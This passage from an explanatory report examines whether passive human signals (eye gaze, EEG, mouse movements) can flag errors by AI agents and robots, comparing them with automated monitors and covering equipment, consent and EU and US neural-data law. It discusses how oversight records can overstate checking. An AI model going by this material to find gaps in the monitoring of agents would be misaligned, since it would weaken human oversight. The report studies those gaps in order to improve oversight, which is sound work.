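
Other researchers use gaze to adapt an answer to its reader. In *GazeSummary* (2026), a language model summarised academic papers using a map of where each person had looked. Readers found these summaries more useful than ones based only on the text. A reader's interest in a passage is a reasonable guide to what a summary should contain, but it doesn't show whether the passage is true.

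An example in *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) shows how hard it can be to interpret gaze. An AI model received a record of someone's gaze as they read about superdeterminism, an idea in quantum physics. The record included frequent returns to the word "theorem", a return to the opening lines after 47 seconds and two brief glances at the edge of the monitor. The reader may have been confused, interested or doubtful, and the record alone can't show which.

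Some systems replace the reader with software trained to predict how long people will look at each word, which produces *synthetic* gaze data cheaply. When Lopez-Cardona's group tried such data on the answers whose readers had all agreed, there was no longer a significant difference between preferred and rejected answers. Synthetic gaze data might still help train a language model, but it cannot show that a particular person has noticed a particular mistake.

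### Reviewing AI-written code

Khojah's group studied how developers review code that they believe an AI wrote. The 32 participants, from 20 organisations, each reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as the output of a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI. Some participants saw a section with the label and others saw the same section without it, so differences in the code could not explain the results.

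Developers looked longer at complicated code when it was labelled. The label added about 15 seconds of fixation time (60%) in a section of 25 lines and about 5 seconds (33%) in a denser section of six lines. It made little difference in very simple sections. The label was highlighted and included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, so it may have attracted attention for reasons other than distrust of AI.

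Many of the developers said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. The researchers measured thoroughness by the length of the eyes' jumps, since people who read line by line make shorter jumps than people who skim. The label had no detectable effect on jump length. The developers seem to have spent more time on the code without scanning it more closely, although jump length is only a rough guide to how carefully someone reads.

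The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score whether anyone found them, so we don't know whether the extra time helped. They cite an earlier study by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked longer at faulty code also found more faults. This doesn't show that looking longer helped them find the faults, because people may also look longer at a fault after they find it.

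Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review. Some treated it as a specification, looking back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched. This could help with the recognition step, because the prompt describes what the code is supposed to do. It won't help if that description is wrong.

The files contained 77 lines on average, and participants had up to ten minutes for each. At ten minutes per file, reviewing 1,000 changed lines would take more than two hours. Few developers who skim an agent's work will look at it as closely as these participants did.

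### Gaze as a record of inspection

Gaze can be useful even when nobody reacts to an error, because it shows which parts of an agent's work someone has looked at. An observer's lack of reaction is evidence that a step was correct only if they looked at it, so a system could send unviewed steps to another person or program to check.

Calmness is often weak evidence even for the steps that someone did view. Suppose that a step is wrong with probability *p*, and that the detector has a sensitivity *s* and a false-alarm rate *f* for steps the observer looks at. If it raises no alarm, then

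P(error | viewed, no alarm) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

With the household robot's numbers, *s* is 0.45 for errors that the owner sees. If 1% of the robot's actions are wrong and *f* is 10%, the probability of an error falls to 0.6% when the owner looks and stays calm. For the coding agent, *s* is 0.11 and the probability falls only to 0.99%, so the developer's calm is almost no evidence that the code is correct. Knowing that the developer looked at the code and made no objection would be more informative. If the developer recognised 40% of errors and reported every error they recognised, their silence would reduce the probability to 0.6%.

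Whether to send unviewed steps for another check depends on where the errors are. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and makes 10 errors. A developer views 250 steps and recognises 40% of the errors in them. A second reviewer has time for another 250 steps and catches 80% of the errors there. The table shows how many errors they would catch together.

| Steps given to the second reviewer | Errors spread evenly | Half the errors in the steps the developer viewed |
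|---|---:|---:|
| The same 250 steps | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 250 steps at random | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 250 unviewed steps | 3.0 | 3.3 |

When errors are spread evenly, checking the unviewed steps works best, though only slightly better than checking at random. It works worst when the developer has concentrated on the riskiest parts. Developers in Khojah's experiment did look longer at complicated code, which probably contains more mistakes. A system should therefore combine gaze records with an estimate of each step's risk, instead of assuming that viewed steps are safe.

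It also makes more sense to record whether someone has looked at each paragraph or function than whether they have looked at each word. In the experiment by Lopez-Cardona's group, people never fixated on about half of the words in the answers. They may still have read some of those words, because readers can take in a short word while looking at the one beside it. A system that treated every word without a fixation as unread would send about half of each answer for checking.

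Eye trackers can also assign a look to the wrong line. To correct for this, Lopez-Cardona's group used software that checked whether the gaze seemed to jump to another line and further to the right. If it did, the software moved it back to the line the person had just been reading. This works for someone who reads steadily, but if someone skims down a page, the rule could make a real jump look like careful reading. A record of inspection would then overstate how carefully the person had checked the text.

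Looking doesn't prove understanding either, as the radiologists who missed the gorilla showed. A developer may look at a function for 20 seconds while thinking about something else. People may also change their behaviour if they know the record matters. If a company accepted an approval only after the developer had looked at every function, some would run their eyes down the page just to be able to click "approve".

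The gaze record is most reliable when it shows that someone did not look at something. If a developer approves a command without looking anywhere near it, their approval is not evidence that the command is correct. A system could then ask the developer to read the command or could send it to another reviewer. An ordinary log can show that the developer never opened a file, so that case doesn't require an eye tracker.

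### Explicit feedback and automated checks

Explicit feedback is a simpler way to find errors than passive signals such as gaze and EEG. It needs no equipment, but people rarely give it. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users rate a chatbot's answers with a thumbs up or down. Gaze or EEG recordings could in principle capture a user's reaction to every answer they read, but these reactions would be much harder to interpret than ratings.

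Automated checks, such as tests that run the agent's code and AI models that review its commands, can cover every action that an agent records, whether or not anyone is watching. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the company planted, while in the coding example 1.7% of errors lead to an alarm from the passive detector. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous and most programming errors are subtler. But the gap is so large that few companies would choose the passive detector first.

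The passive detector would also add little to an automated check. Suppose the check catches 8 of an agent's 10 errors in 1,000 steps, and the detector is as likely to catch the other two as any of those eight. The detector would then catch an average of 0.03 additional errors. If it raised false alarms on 10% of the 250 steps the developer viewed, there would be 25 false alarms, or about 740 for each additional error.

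However, people can recognize errors that automated checks miss. A test covers only what someone thought to test, and an AI reviewer may misinterpret a request in the same way as the agent. A user may see at once that a polite email will offend a particular client, or that a household robot has put a fragile vase within reach of a toddler. Passive signals are most useful in such cases, provided the user is looking.

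### Equipment

The simplest equipment is a webcam, but it doesn't work equally well for everyone. Chang's participants had to position their heads inside a box on the screen and calibrate the software before a session, and the website used large text to make up for the imprecise eye tracking. The researchers required a calibration accuracy of at least 70%, but still excluded 24 of 83 workers after checking their gaze data and summaries of what they had read.

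A separate eye tracker is more precise. Khojah's group attached one to the bottom of a monitor and kept the lighting and screen brightness constant, which is easier in a laboratory than in an office with windows. Eye-tracking glasses would work better for the owner of a household robot, who moves around. But *GazeSummary* noted in January 2026 that no affordable smart glasses had built-in gaze tracking, so its participants had to use a tracker attached to a laptop.

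EEG demands much more of the user. In *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, participants wore 64 electrodes with conductive gel, and the tasks took about three and a half hours including breaks. The researchers discarded data from four of the 18 participants because the eye tracking was too noisy. Wyman and Hirshfield showed that three electrodes can be enough to detect some error responses, but few developers will want to wear even three to skim an agent's code.

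### Consent

A camera used to detect reactions can also record people who have nothing to do with the agent. Stiber and colleagues marked out a recording area around their coffee robot with tape and put up signs. One camera only detected whether someone had entered the area and stored no video. The others started recording when someone stepped in. The researchers kept only the recordings of people who had filled out a consent form, and they left out the speech of passers-by. A robot in a family kitchen would need similar precautions for guests and children.

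Mouse movements are easier to collect without anyone noticing. Chang's group warn that their results might encourage companies to track users' mouse or even eye movements without consent. Even when employers ask for consent, European data-protection authorities consider it unreliable in most cases, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. A record of which lines a developer examined could help to find unchecked code, but a manager could also use it to judge how hard the developer works.

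### Law

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A detector that labels an employee's face as frustrated would probably fall under the ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers detectors that use brain responses. An observer's brain response to an error depends partly on surprise, which the Act's preamble lists as an emotion, but the Act doesn't say whether a response lasting a fraction of a second counts. A company might argue that a detector on a factory robot serves safety, but this would be harder to argue for a coding agent.

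Recording where someone looked doesn't in itself involve inferring an emotion, so the ban may not apply to it. The Act's broader category of emotion recognition systems also includes systems that infer *intentions* from biometric data, such as physical or behavioural characteristics. Software that uses gaze to work out which object a person means to pick up could belong to this category. Where such systems are legal, companies that use them generally have to tell the people exposed to them.

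Several places have also passed laws on neural data. California has treated it as sensitive personal information since 2025. Its definition covers measurements of nervous system activity, which include EEG, but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. A guess about someone's state of mind based on their gaze or mouse use is therefore probably excluded. Colorado extended its privacy law to neural data in 2024, but only if a company uses the data to identify people. The law also doesn't cover people in their role as employees.

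Chile went further and amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information obtained from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, which sells EEG headsets, to delete the brain data of a former senator who had bought one.
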